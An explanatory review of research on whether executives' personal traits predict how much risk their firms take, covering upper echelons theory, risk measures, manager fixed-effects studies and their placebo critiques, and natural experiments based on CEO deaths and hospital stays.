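# Do Executives' Personal Traits Predict How Much Risk Their Firms Take?

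## What counts as a trait, as risk and as prediction

Researchers in management and corporate finance study whether executives' personal characteristics help to explain how uncertain their companies' results are. The characteristics range from age and schooling to narcissism and living through a natural disaster in childhood, and the measures of risk include daily swings in the share price and the size of the company's debts. Most of the evidence concerns chief executives (CEOs) of American companies. *The impact of CEO attributes on corporate decision-making and outcomes* (Osei Bonsu, Liu and Yawson, 2023) reviewed 232 articles published in leading accounting, finance and management journals between 2000 and 2021. Of these studies, 77% dealt with US firms and 3.4% compared countries.

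In this field, a trait is any lasting personal characteristic of an executive, including personality, sex, age and the effects of life events. Osei Bonsu and colleagues sort the characteristics that researchers have studied into demographic facts and experience, social and political connections, and underlying attributes such as personality, values and ideology. They adapted this scheme from Bromiley and Rau's (2016) *Social, Behavioral, and Cognitive Influences on Upper Echelons During Strategy Process*. Connections fit the word "trait" least well, since they depend on other people and can end when an executive leaves a job.

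Executives' age and sex are easy to look up, but their personality is harder to measure. Few chief executives will take a psychological test for a researcher, so most studies of personality rely on a proxy, which is something observable that stands for the trait. For example, the size of the CEO's photograph in the annual report has been used as a proxy for narcissism. Proxies introduce error, since a large photograph may reflect the designer's taste. Bekos and Chari (2026), in *Upper Echelons Theory*, count this among the main weaknesses of the field. Background facts about executives are noisier than direct psychological measures, which can make findings inconsistent.

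### Upper echelons theory

Most of this work is based on the theory in Hambrick and Mason's (1984) *Upper Echelons*, which proposed that the backgrounds of top managers partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Until then, Bekos and Chari write, organisation theorists mostly held that inertia and outside constraints left managers little influence, while strategy scholars explained a company's choices by its industry and competitors.

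Their argument starts from bounded rationality, the idea that people have limited knowledge and a limited capacity to work things out. A large strategic decision involves more information than anyone can process, so executives fall back on experience and mental shortcuts. Bekos and Chari describe how executives filter information in sequence. An executive looks in only some directions (a limited field of vision), takes in only part of what is there (selective perception), and then gives that part a meaning (interpretation). For example, if a manufacturer's sales began to fall, a chief executive who came up through research might follow rivals' products closely but largely ignore lenders' terms, notice one new product in particular, and conclude that the company must spend more on development. A former accountant might start from the same facts and decide to cut costs. *Upper echelons theory*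 (Hambrick, 2007) restates the premise that executives' experiences, values and personalities shape how they interpret their situations, and through that what they choose.

Hambrick and others later added that traits can shape a company only as far as the executive is free to act, a freedom researchers call managerial discretion. It depends on the board, the law, the industry and the owners. Bekos and Chari cite a 1990 study in which the characteristics of top management teams influenced strategic change more in the computer industry, where managers have wide latitude, than in natural gas, where they have little. *Differences in managerial discretion across countries* (Crossland and Hambrick, 2011) similarly found that CEOs have more impact on performance in countries whose institutions allow them more discretion, with the United States at the high end and Japan at the low end. Heavy job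 demands should also strengthen the influence of traits, because an executive under pressure has less time for analysis and relies more on habit.

The discretion condition makes the theory easier to test, since a trait should have more effect when the executive has more freedom. But researchers who find no effect can blame low discretion unless they measured it beforehand.

Researchers disagree about whose traits to study. Hambrick and Mason expected the whole top team to predict outcomes better than the CEO alone. Critics reply that CEOs hold the most power and that different subgroups of managers handle different decisions. Research on risk has mostly looked at CEOs.

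### Pay, oversight and selection

Economists usually begin with incentives. Agency theory, the standard economic account of hired managers, assumes that managers prefer the safer of two strategies with similar expected value. As Hoskisson, Chirico and colleagues (2017) explain in *Managerial risk taking*, it follows that owners should use pay and monitoring to get better results. According to *Not all Risk Taking is Born Equal*, managers are expected to be cautious because their careers and much of their wealth depend on a single company, while shareholders can spread their money over hundreds. On this account, two quite different people with the same contract and board should behave much alike. However, the same paper judges that there is only weak evidence that pay makes executives cautious.

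Another rival explanation is selection. Boards often appoint an executive because they already want a certain policy. Bekos and Chari give the example of companies that hire a CEO from outside to overcome inertia. The new CEO then makes large changes because the board asked for them. Executives choose companies too, and a person who enjoys gambles may avoid a water utility. Either way, the trait and the firm's risk-taking will be correlated in the data even if the trait doesn't cause the risk-taking.

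These accounts have different implications when only one factor changes. Agency theory implies that a firm's risk-taking will change if the board rewrites the pay contract of the same CEO. Suppose instead that a CEO dies suddenly and a successor with a different temperament takes over on the same contract. Upper echelons theory implies that risk-taking will change, while pure selection implies that it should not, because the board still wants the old policy and will look for someone to carry it out. All of these processes could operate at once, in proportions that vary by company, and simply comparing bold and cautious CEOs cannot separate their effects.

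### Measures of firm risk

Firm risk is how uncertain a company's results are. Researchers measure it from the results themselves or from policies they believe make results less certain.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stock-price volatility (how widely the share's returns swing) | Investors' changing view of everything that could affect the firm | Which swings come from the market or the industry rather than the executive; rare disasters that have not yet happened |
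| Earnings volatility (how much profit varies over time) | Uncertainty in the business itself | Detail, since ten years give only ten annual figures; swings that accountants have smoothed away |
| Leverage (the share of financing that is debt) | How hard a bad year would hit the owners | The safety of the underlying business, since firms with steady income can carry more debt |
| Cash holdings | The cushion against a bad year; researchers read a thin one as boldness | The motive, since firms in risky businesses may hold more cash for that very reason |
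| Research and development (R&D) spending | Money that goes into projects that may fail | Whether the firm's results in fact become less certain |
| Acquisitions | Large bets that are hard to reverse | The kind of purchase, since buying an unrelated business can steady total income |

Leverage raises the risk to a firm's owners. Suppose two firms each own assets worth $100 million, and one of them owes lenders $50 million. If the assets lose 10% of their value, the owners of the debt-free firm lose 10% of their stake and the owners of the indebted firm lose 20%. Researchers who measure debt against the company's market value can mistake a fall in the share price for new borrowing by the CEO, because both raise the ratio.

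R&D spending, which many studies treat as a sign of risk-taking, is the measure with the most direct evidence against it. *Is R&D Risky?* (Bromiley, Rau and Zhang, 2017) compared it with 11 indicators of firm risk, using between 1,907 and 3,908 firms over 13 years, and found no consistent positive relation. Total R&D spending and R&D intensity (spending as a share of sales) also did not correlate positively with each other, so two researchers who both measure R&D may rank the same companies quite differently.

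A later paper, *Is Innovating Risky?* (2024), suggests why earlier results conflict. Whether a scientist succeeds in the laboratory has little to do with the stock market, so the risk of an innovation is at first specific to the firm. Once the firm begins to sell the result, its fortunes depend more on the whole market. If that is right, R&D is related to risk, but the kind of risk depends on when it is measured. This explanation is more useful for studying R&D itself than for using R&D to measure a CEO's boldness.

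*All risk-taking is not the same* (2018), a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), argues that different risk-taking choices can have substantially different and sometimes competing effects on a firm. A trait associated with more acquisitions is therefore not necessarily associated with more volatile results, and a finding about one measure of risk is weak evidence about another.

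Executives also think about risk differently from researchers. Volatility measures risk as the spread of possible outcomes around their average. *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking*, which drew together studies of how managers think, concluded that managers take risks and have preferences about them, but decide in ways that differ from weighing the average outcome against the spread. A CEO who seems reckless judging by the firm's share volatility may not have seen their decisions as gambles.

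### Three meanings of "predict"

Saying that a trait predicts risk can mean that the two went together in past data (association), that the trait makes the firm riskier (causation), or that knowing the trait improves guesses about executives who haven't been studied (forecasting). Hambrick and Mason used "predicted" for a theory that is clearly about causes, and later writers switch between the meanings fairly freely.

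A trait can help predict risk without causing it. Suppose that oil exploration companies, which have volatile shares, like to hire geologists as chief executives. Across the stock market, training in geology will then be correlated with volatility, and it will help a forecaster who knows the CEO's degree and nothing about the company. But a geologist in charge of a supermarket chain would not make its shares volatile, and a forecaster who already knew each company's industry would gain little or nothing from the degree. A trait may also cause some risk and still be useless for forecasting, because its effect is small compared with everything else that affects the company's risk.

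The three meanings of prediction require different evidence. To show an association, a researcher needs only a sample. To show causation, the researcher also needs some way to rule out selection. One approach is to study exogenous departures, in which an executive leaves for reasons unrelated to the firm's condition, such as sudden death or illness. Shaver (2019), in *Causal Identification Through a Cumulative Body of Research*, argues that, given the questions and data in strategy research, only an accumulation of studies can establish cause. To show that traits can forecast risk, the researcher needs an out-of-sample test, in which a model built on one set of companies is judged by its predictions for others. This test is necessary because a model can fit old data closely by picking up accidents that will not recur.

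### Fixed effects, R-squared and placebo tests

Most studies in the field use regression, a method that estimates how an outcome changes with one variable while holding other measured variables constant. It cannot hold constant what nobody has measured, and company culture is an obvious example. Fixed effects are a partial remedy. A firm fixed effect gives each company its own baseline, so that the comparison runs between different years of the same company. A year fixed effect removes whatever hit all companies at once, such as a financial crisis. A manager fixed effect is the part of a firm's policy that the model attributes to one manager's presence. Together they give an equation of this form:

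*firm risk = measured features of the firm + measured features of the manager + firm effect + manager effect + year effect + remainder*

The model cannot separate a manager's effect from the firm's if the manager spends a whole career at one company and no other managers join or leave. A manager effect also combines all of a person's lasting characteristics, so it cannot show whether the source was a childhood experience, a personality or a skill. Because it includes traits that never change, such as birthplace, the model cannot estimate their effects separately.

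R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a model accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Coles and Li (2023), in *An Empirical Assessment of Empirical Corporate Finance*, split the variation in firm risk at US companies from 1993 to 2018. Firm effects accounted for 39.5%, year effects for 23.9%, manager effects for 15.5%, measured features of the firm for 7.8% and measured features of managers for 1.2%, which left 12.1% unexplained. These percentages describe how well the model fits the data and do not establish cause. R-squared also rises whenever a researcher adds variables, even meaningless ones, and a model with manager effects adds one for each of several thousand managers. Adjusted R-squared corrects for the number of variables.

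A placebo test checks for the same problem more directly by repeating the analysis on data where the effect cannot exist. A researcher might assign the CEOs to companies at random, or pretend each arrived in a different year. If the method still finds that CEOs matter about as much as before, the original result is not good evidence that they do.

Statistical significance is a weaker check than it sounds. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. If they test a trait that doesn't predict risk against six measures of risk that are unrelated to each other, they have about a one in four chance of finding at least one significant result.

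### How much a small correlation tells you

Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a trait has a correlation of 0.15 with firm risk. Squaring the correlation gives an R-squared of 0.0225, so the trait accounts for about 2% of the variation in risk.

An executive one standard deviation above average on the trait scores higher than about 84% of executives. (A standard deviation measures the typical distance from the average.) The best guess for this executive's firm is a risk level 0.15 standard deviations above average. The spread of possible outcomes around that guess is 0.99 standard deviations, only slightly narrower than the spread of 1 without knowing the trait. The firm has about a 56% chance of above-median risk, compared with 50% without knowing the trait. If the executive is two standard deviations above average,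 as roughly one in 44 are, the chance is 62%.

In a sample of 1,000 firms, that same correlation would be highly statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one as large in only about two of every million samples. But a board choosing between two candidates one standard deviation apart on the trait, and taking the correlation at face value, could expect the higher scorer to run the riskier firm only about 54 times in 100.

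## Managers who move from one firm to another

Researchers can study executives who change employers to separate a manager's effect from the firm's. If a company carries less debt than usual during an executive's tenure, and the same happens at the executive's next company, the executive becomes a more plausible explanation. In *Managing with Style* (2003), Bertrand and Schoar turned this reasoning into a method that finance and accounting researchers still use widely.

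Bertrand and Schoar's "Managing with Style" uses Forbes records of the CEOs of the 800 largest US firms from 1969 to 1999, and Execucomp, a database of the five best-paid executives at 1,500 public firms, from 1992 to 1999. It includes only firms where at least one top executive also worked at another firm, with at least three years in each job. This left about 600 firms and just over 500 managers, who stayed a little over five years on average. The sample excludes banks, insurers and utilities. Only 117 of the managers moved from one CEO job to another. Many of the rest ran divisions or held other senior posts, and 58 moved between jobs as chief financial officer (CFO).

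### The regression

For each company policy, Bertrand and Schoar estimated an equation of this form:

*y(i,t) = α(t) + γ(i) + βX(i,t) + λ(CEO) + λ(CFO) + λ(other) + ε(i,t)*

- *y(i,t)* is the policy of firm *i* in year *t*, for example its leverage.
- *α(t)* is the year effect.
- *γ(i)* is the firm effect.
- *X(i,t)* stands for measured features of the firm that change over time, such as size and profitability, and *β* for how strongly the policy varies with them.
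- The three *λ* terms are the manager fixed effects. Each mover has one, and the group depends on whether the last job was CEO, CFO or something else.
- *ε(i,t)* is the remainder.

A mover has the same *λ* at both firms. Suppose debt usually makes up 30% of a company's financing, but 36% during one executive's stay. The executive then joins a company where debt is usually 20%, and it averages 24% while they are there. If the two stays are about equally long, the estimated *λ* will be close to five percentage points, between the six-point increase at the first company and the four-point increase at the second. If debt had instead fallen by six points at the second company, the estimate would be close to zero.

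Bertrand and Schoar estimated the equation without the *λ* terms, then with the terms for CEOs only, then with the terms for all three groups. They compared the adjusted R-squared values to see how much managers added to the equation's explanatory power.

| Policy | Without managers | Adding CEOs | Adding all executives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leverage | 39% | 39% | 41% |
| Interest coverage (earnings divided by interest payments) | 31% | 31% | 41% |
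| Cash holdings | 77% | 78% | 80% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 71% | 72% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 28% | 36% |
| R&D spending | 78% | 79% | 83% |
| Capital spending | 91% | 94% | 96% |
| Overhead costs as a share of sales | 46% | 83% | 83% |

The results don't support the idea that CEOs affect how much debt a firm takes on. Adding CEOs to the model leaves the share of variation in leverage it explains at 39%. A test of whether all the CEO effects are zero gives a p-value of 0.53, so chance alone would produce a result at least this strong about half the time. The small gain for leverage comes from CFOs and other executives, and CFOs also have the strongest effect on interest coverage. Managers matter more for acquisitions, where adding them raises the share explained by 11 points, but most of that gain comes from division heads and chief operating officers. CEOs do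 have clear effects on dividends and overhead costs.

The estimated differences between managers are large. Bertrand and Schoar put the gap in leverage between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles at 0.16, though the percentiles in their table, −0.05 and 0.09, are 0.14 apart. Average leverage is 0.34. For acquisitions, the gap is almost one purchase a year, while the average firm makes about 0.7. These gaps probably overstate the true ones, because estimation error spreads the estimates out. Bertrand and Schoar gave more weight to the more precise estimates, which reduces the overstatement but doesn't eliminate it.

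Managers who carry more debt tend to hold less cash, which fits a general willingness to take financial risks. But managers who buy more companies spend less on R&D and on plant and equipment. A researcher who counts both acquisitions and R&D as risk-taking would rate the same manager as bold on one measure and cautious on the other.

### Whether a style carries over to the next job

A rise in R-squared doesn't show that a manager behaves the same way in both jobs, because one unusual spell at one firm can produce a large effect. Bertrand and Schoar therefore ran a more direct test. For each manager in each job, they calculated the average difference between the firm's actual leverage and the leverage predicted from the firm, the year and the firm's measured features. They then measured how well the difference in the first job predicted the difference in the second.

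One point of extra leverage in the first job goes with about half a point in the second, according to the paper's text, though the coefficient in its table is 0.40. Cash holdings (0.74), dividends (0.80) and R&D (0.65) carry over more strongly, and acquisitions about as much (0.49). The coefficient is only 0.05 for capital spending and 0.14 for overhead costs. Yet CEO effects nearly doubled the R-squared for overhead, so a large gain in R-squared is evidently weak evidence of a lasting style.

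Even strong carry-over could come from selection, because a board that has already decided to borrow more might hire someone with a record of borrowing. Bertrand and Schoar tested this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early and left on the real date of arrival. If the firm had already been changing course, its policy in those years should resemble the manager's record in the first job. It didn't. The coefficient for leverage fell from 0.40 to 0.02, and only two coefficients across all the policies were statistically significant.

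This is good evidence against the idea that firms start to change first and then hire a manager who suits the change. But the board may still have wanted a change and waited for the new manager to carry it out, as Bertrand and Schoar acknowledge in a footnote. They also argue that if firms hired managers to suit their circumstances, some of the manager effects would really be effects of those circumstances, and the estimates would grow when the regression stopped controlling for the firm's measured features. When they removed those controls, the estimates hardly changed. This result supports their argument only if the measured features capture what boards respond to.

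Bertrand and Schoar set out to test whether firms' policies change systematically with who is in charge. They say they do not estimate the causal effect of managers on firms, because "there is no such thing as a random allocation of top executives".

### Scrambled careers

Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, tried to replicate these results and found manager effects that were generally smaller and less statistically significant. Because of this discrepancy, they ran a placebo test in which they kept the managers' periods of employment but randomly assigned the managers to firms where they had never worked. The results were generally as strong as those from the real data.

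Carow (2024) reports in *A critical assessment of the two-way fixed-effects model* that Jarosiewicz and Ross examined 14 outcomes for three types of executive and found significant effects more often in the scrambled data than in the real data. They also scrambled the data behind the carry-over test and still found similar correlations between a manager's two jobs. Fee, Hadlock and Pierce had already reported in 2013 that the effects of CEOs who moved between firms stayed significant after scrambling. They suspected that this was because company policies tend to change slowly.

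To illustrate that explanation, suppose a firm's leverage over ten years is 20, 22, 25, 30, 34, 36, 35, 31, 26 and 21%.

1. The firm effect takes out the average, which is 28%. What remains is a slow wave: below average for three years, above it for five, then below it for two.
2. A computer assigns a manager who never worked there to years four to eight. Leverage averages 33.2% in those years and 22.8% in the others, so the regression gives the manager an effect of 10.4 points. This imaginary manager accounts for 83% of the variation around the firm's average.
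3. That was a lucky draw, but a five-year stay could start in any of six years. Averaged over all six, the imaginary manager accounts for 36% of the variation.
4. If the same ten figures came in random order, a five-year stay would account for 11% on average. Adjusted R-squared corrects for this 11%, because it treats the years as unrelated to one another. The other 25 points look like style.

A real mover has a single effect estimated across two firms, so the waves in the two firms' debt will sometimes cancel out. If the second firm's debt follows a similar but unrelated wave, both percentages roughly halve, but the gap between them remains. Bertrand and Schoar's leverage regression contains more than 450 manager effects, and each can pick up part of a wave. Bertrand and Schoar allowed for related errors within a firm when they tested significance, but adjusted R-squared doesn't correct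 for them.

Slow-moving policies don't explain everything Jarosiewicz and Ross found. Two unrelated firms should be on the same side of their averages about as often as on opposite sides, so slow-moving policies alone don't obviously explain a correlation between a scrambled manager's two jobs. But if random careers produce a correlation similar to the real one, the carry-over test isn't strong evidence of style. The real correlation would need to be clearly larger than the scrambled one.

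Jarosiewicz and Ross argue that the apparent power of manager effects may be largely a statistical artefact, and that style may be too complex to detect in financial statements. They do not claim that managers have no style. The same doubt applies to the 15.5% of variation in firm risk that Coles and Li attribute to managers, since that estimate comes from the same type of model.

### When the scrambling test misleads

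Carow tested whether scrambling can reliably tell real manager effects from false ones by simulating 10,000 datasets in which the answer was known. Each dataset covered 100 firms over 15 years, and Carow varied the number of managers per firm and the share who moved. Managers affected the outcome in some datasets, while only the firm or only chance did in others. Carow then scrambled each dataset and compared the results.

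| What drives the simulated outcome | Significant effects, real careers | Significant effects, scrambled careers | Share explained by people falls after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms, plus the sum of people's effects | 10,000 | 8,774 | 9,064 |
| Firms, plus the average of people's effects | 4,174 | 2,655 | 7,479 |
| Firms only | 2,489 | 2,305 | 5,153 |
| Chance only | 24 | 23 | 4,986 |

When managers' effects were real and additive, the estimated effects were still significant after scrambling in 88% of the datasets. A researcher who took that significance as proof of an artefact would usually have been wrong. If executives shape policy, their stays create multi-year runs in a firm's policy, and a scrambled manager can be credited with part of a run produced by someone else.

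Carow's simulations also produced the opposite mistake, with significant effects for people when only firms mattered. This happened in about a quarter of the datasets, mostly those with few movers, including all 1,000 where 5% of people moved and 582 of the 1,000 where 15% did. With so few movers to separate people from firms, the regression attributes a firm's usual level to its staff. Scrambling is also least informative in such data, because reassigning people who never move barely changes the links between firms.

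The share of variation that people explain is a better guide than statistical significance to whether people have real effects. After scrambling, that share fell in 91% of the datasets where people had real, additive effects, and in about half of those where they had no effect.

Carow therefore recommends scrambling the real data and recording how much the share changes, then repeating this with the same people, firms and dates but a simulated outcome that people do affect. The second result shows how far the share should fall if the effects are real. Carow tried this on 4,076 supervisory board directors, 11% of whom had moved, at 156 listed German firms. With the simulated outcome, directors' share fell from 19% to 15% on average, and it fell in 90 of 100 runs. None of the three real measures passed the test, as the share rose in all 100 scrambles for return on equity and in most of them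 for return on assets and for stock returns.

That failure is weak evidence about CEOs, since German supervisory directors oversee a company without running it. But it shows that the test can produce a clear negative result. Carow concludes that researchers can keep using the method but should test each dataset and outcome separately.

This only partly answers the challenge to Bertrand and Schoar. It weakens one part, because significant results in scrambled data are compatible with real effects. The warning about few movers helps them much less, because low mobility is mainly a problem for a related method that also estimates effects for people who never change firms. Every manager with an effect in Bertrand and Schoar's regression changed firms. By Carow's account, Jarosiewicz and Ross also found that scrambling did not reduce the amount of variation that managers explained, which is a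 more telling comparison than statistical significance.

Carow's simulations also leave out slow drift, the most likely source of false style. The random part of each simulated outcome is independent from one year to the next, whereas a real company's debt this year is usually close to last year's. Such drift would raise the share of variation explained in both real and scrambled data, and could hide a modest real effect. If the data fail the scrambling test, style may still exist, but the data cannot separate it from drift.

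### Manager effects on systematic risk

Bertrand and Schoar studied policies, most of which are indirect measures of risk. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, applied the same method to the behaviour of the share price. Part of a share's movement follows the whole market, and investors cannot escape it by holding many different shares. This is systematic risk. The rest is specific to the firm and largely averages out in a broad portfolio. Researchers separate the two with a regression on daily returns:

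*firm's return − safe return = constant + beta × (market return − safe return) + remainder*

Beta measures systematic risk. If a share has a beta of 1.5 and the market falls by 10%, the share will tend to fall by about 15%. The spread of the part of a share's returns that market movements don't explain measures the risk specific to the firm.

Schoar and colleagues estimated beta for each firm and year from 1992 to 2016, using 1,675 US firms and 1,683 executives who had worked for at least three years at each of two or more of these firms. With only firm and year effects, the adjusted R-squared for beta was 42.9%. Adding CEO effects raised it to 45.6%, and adding effects for all executives raised it to 50.1%. The gain for total share volatility was smaller, from 62.0% to 66.6%. A manager at the 25th percentile of the estimated manager effects was associated with a beta 0.201 lower, and one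 at the 75th with a beta 0.161 higher. If the market fell by 10%, the shares of the second manager's firm would be expected to fall by about 3.6 percentage points more than those of the first manager's firm.

Debt does not account for most of this. After Schoar and colleagues removed the influence of borrowing from beta, managers still added about six points. In a 2019 draft, they also grouped the other policies that Bertrand and Schoar had studied into three styles, which accounted for only 4.1% of the variation in manager effects on beta. They suggest that managers also choose among projects in ways that don't appear in the accounts. For example, two managers may spend the same amount on R&D, but on projects with quite different exposure to the economy. That is reasonable, but the styles would also explain little if beta drifted for reasons unrelated to the manager.

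To show that the manager effects were more than chance, Schoar and colleagues counted how many were significant at the 5% level. They found 703 of 1,628, when chance should produce about 81. Carow objects that this benchmark can mislead, because the structure of a dataset affects how many significant results to expect.

A rough calculation suggests that the objection is serious. Schoar and colleagues used standard errors that allow for correlated errors within a group of observations, normally a firm. Most movers appear at only two firms, so the standard error for a manager depends on how much the results at those two firms differ. When the results happen to be similar, the standard error is close to zero and the effect looks highly significant. If managers had no effect and spent equal time at two firms, about 45% of them would still pass the usual threshold for significance at the 10% level,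 40% at the 5% level and 32% at the 1% level. Schoar and colleagues report 49%, 43% and 35%, only slightly more than might appear if managers had no effect. The calculation assumes that the groups are firms and that errors follow a bell curve, and it ignores overlaps between movers. Their separate test of all the effects together doesn't resolve the objection, because it makes no allowance for correlated errors within a firm.

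Schoar and colleagues also find that a firm's beta rises as soon as it hires a manager with a "beta-increasing" style, and stays higher. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they sorted managers into styles by estimated effects that already include the years after the hire. A manager whose arrival happened to coincide with a rise in beta would be more likely to end up in the beta-increasing group.

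Managers who had higher estimated effects on beta also had higher effects on stock returns. The difference in returns between managers at the 25th and 75th percentiles of beta effects was about five percentage points a year. This fits finance theory, in which investors demand higher returns for bearing systematic risk. It also makes it less likely that the beta effects are purely measurement error, although a firm's beta can really change without the manager causing it.

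### Small firms and boards

If managers do shape risk, their effects should be larger where they have more discretion. Schoar and colleagues found larger effects on beta, in either direction, in smaller firms and in firms without an independent board. They also found some evidence of larger effects where a firm had underperformed its peers in the year before the executive arrived. In the first working-paper version, the effect on beta was 0.116 smaller in a firm at the 75th percentile of size than in one at the 25th. Size was the only one of six firm and market conditions that mattered significantly for beta in that version. The result on boards came in a later revision.

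This is what upper echelons theory predicts, but noise could also produce the larger effects at small firms. The comparison uses the absolute size of each effect, so where beta fluctuates more from year to year, estimates will lie further from zero even if managers have no influence. Schoar and colleagues found larger effects at firms with more volatile betas. If small firms have less stable betas, they would show larger "manager effects" for this reason alone.

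The result on boards is harder to explain in this way, since board independence doesn't directly affect how precisely beta can be measured. This result is probably the most useful part of the study for judging whether oversight limits a manager's influence. But firms without independent boards may differ in other ways, such as in who owns them, and researchers can rarely assign boards at random. A good check would be to repeat the comparison with scrambled careers, in which managers are matched to firms where they never worked. If their effects were also larger at firms without independent boards, the board would not be the reason.

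### From manager effects to traits

Even if a manager effect survived scrambling, it would not show which trait was behind it. Bertrand and Schoar examined two CEO characteristics directly, comparing different CEOs of the same firm, so this part of their study did not require anyone to move. Firms had leverage about 2.5 percentage points higher, and held less cash, under CEOs born ten years later. Because the regression controls for calendar year, it cannot separate birth year from age, and the result could reflect either. Firms whose CEOs had a business degree (MBA) paid lower dividends, but their leverage was not significantly different.

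Schoar and colleagues found no relation between managers' age or sex and their effects on beta, though managers who started work in a recession had lower effects. These tests could easily miss a real relation because the effects they try to explain are noisy estimates. Carow adds that this kind of regression tends to understate personal effects, especially as the number of people per firm grows. Neither strong manager effects nor weak links between those effects and traits are good evidence of whether traits matter.

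Neither reply addresses selection. Carow's test can show that policy is more closely associated with particular people than chance would explain, but selection would produce the same pattern. Schoar and colleagues looked for signs that boards hire beta-increasing managers when they expect a rising market, and found none in the firm and market conditions they could measure. They still accept that matching between firms and managers may explain part of their results, and that executives who change firms may have stronger styles than those who stay.

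## Unplanned departures and forecasts on new data

Deaths and illnesses offer a cleaner comparison than the job moves that Bertrand and Schoar studied, because boards don't choose when executives die or fall ill. Forecasting provides a separate test, because information about the CEO should improve predictions for new data if it matters who the CEO is.

### Exits that the board did not choose

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, compared exogenous CEO departures with exits that boards brought about. Their working paper, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covers 8,615 US firms from 1990 to 2007 and counts deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements as exogenous. They found no significant unusual change in leverage, investment, asset growth or profitability after exogenous departures, but unusually large policy changes after exits that boards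 brought about.

The published test measures how widely the changes vary, because an average could hide strong effects. If a cautious CEO dies and a bold one takes over, debt may rise, and in the opposite case it may fall. Across many deaths, these changes would cancel out in the average, but they would still vary more at firms that lost a CEO than at firms that didn't. Fee and colleagues found no such extra variation.

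This null result is good evidence against large differences in CEOs' personal styles in debt, but weak evidence against small ones, as a rough calculation shows. Assume that leverage at a typical firm drifts by about 10 percentage points over three years whoever is in charge. If the leverage CEOs prefer also varies by about 10 points, roughly what the spread of Bertrand and Schoar's estimates implies, replacing one CEO with another at random would raise the typical change from 10 points to about 17. A study of 100 deaths would almost certainly detect that. If CEOs' preferences vary by only three points, the typical change rises to just 10.9, which a study of that size would usually fail to detect.

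The calculation assumes that boards choose successors at random, which they don't. A board that is content with low debt will probably replace a cautious CEO with another cautious one. The firm's borrowing will then stay the same, even if CEOs' temperaments fully determine how much their firms borrow. So the evidence counts only against the idea that executives impose preferences the board didn't ask for.

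The large changes that follow when a board removes a CEO suggest that boards choose a policy and a person together. If a board replaces the CEO to reduce debt and debt then falls, any competent replacement might have followed the same instructions. Or the board may have needed this type of person, because a CEO who likes debt would have resisted the policy or carried it out badly.

Fee and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities by looking at the supply of candidates. If anyone could carry out the policy, the number of candidates should make no difference. If style matters, a board with more candidates can find a closer match for the change it wants, so policy should change more. They found larger changes at firms that probably had more candidates to choose from, and they take this as a sign that executives do affect policy, in ways the board anticipates when it hires them. The evidence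 is only suggestive, because firms in industries with many possible CEOs may also find it easier to change direction.

If they are right, a trait can still cause risk-taking and help an outsider guess what a firm will do next. But the outsider might learn as much by finding out what the board wants.

### A larger sample of deaths

In the working paper *Good and Bad CEOs* (2023, revised May 2026), Jenter, Matveyev and Roth re-examined the question using 449 deaths of sitting CEOs at listed US firms between 1980 and 2012. By their count, Fee and colleagues had 109 deaths and mixed sudden ones with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues separated the two and classed 152 deaths as sudden, mostly accidents, heart attacks and strokes without earlier reports of ill health. They excluded ten suicides because poor results at the firm may have contributed to them.

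Share prices give the clearest sign that these CEOs mattered. Over the four trading days around a sudden death, the average share fell by an insignificant 1.02% relative to the market. But in a tenth of cases it fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. In a normal four-day period, both figures were about 6%. Shares fell by 3.4% on average when the CEO was under 59 and rose by 4.4% when the CEO was over 65. Investors evidently thought that some firms had lost a valuable leader and that others were better off.

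For company results and policies, Jenter and colleagues measured each firm's change from the last financial year before the death to two years after it, and how far that change lay from the average in a group of firms of similar size and industry. The table gives the extra spread at firms whose CEO died, in percentage points (for sales, roughly per cent). An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

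| Outcome | After sudden deaths | After deaths following illness |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets (profit relative to assets) | 1.3* | 0.3 |
| Profit margin | 3.9* | 0.0 |
| Leverage | 2.0 | 1.9* |
| Cash holdings | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Dividend payouts | 2.2* | 1.4* |
| Investment | 0.0 | −1.7* |
| R&D spending | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sales growth | 6.3 | −4.2* |

Average profitability hardly changed after executives died suddenly, as Fee and colleagues had found, but only because gains at some firms offset losses at others. The extra spread across firms was 1.3 points, which is large given that the median firm earned 6% on its assets.

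The results for risk policies are much weaker. Investment and R&D showed no extra spread after sudden deaths, although the R&D figure comes from only 49 firms. The two estimates for leverage are almost identical but differ in statistical significance, mainly because one uses 116 firms and the other 221. Both are consistent with a modest personal effect on debt that a smaller study would miss. But Jenter and colleagues warn against combining the two types of death, because an illness can disrupt the firm for months and gives the board time to plan.

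Cash was the only standard measure of risk-taking that changed clearly on average, falling by 2.3 points after sudden deaths. It fell by 5.2 points in the third of firms where investors reacted worst to the death, and did not fall in the third where they reacted best. Profits also fell in the first group, so lower earnings may explain the drop in cash, and the drop is not good evidence that the new CEOs were bolder.

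### Days in hospital

A CEO's stay in hospital can help show what the same CEO contributes from one year to the next, which a death cannot do because it replaces one CEO with another. To measure this, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, linked the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012 to the national register of hospital patients. They compared each firm's results in years when its CEO spent time in hospital with its results in other years under the same CEO. This removes the usual selection bias because the pairing of CEO and firm stays the same.

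A CEO's ten-day hospital stay lowered operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average. Investment and asset growth also fell, and financial distress became more likely. Stays by other senior managers had about half the effect. Time in hospital understates time away from work. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 working days that year, compared with seven for employees with no hospital stay.

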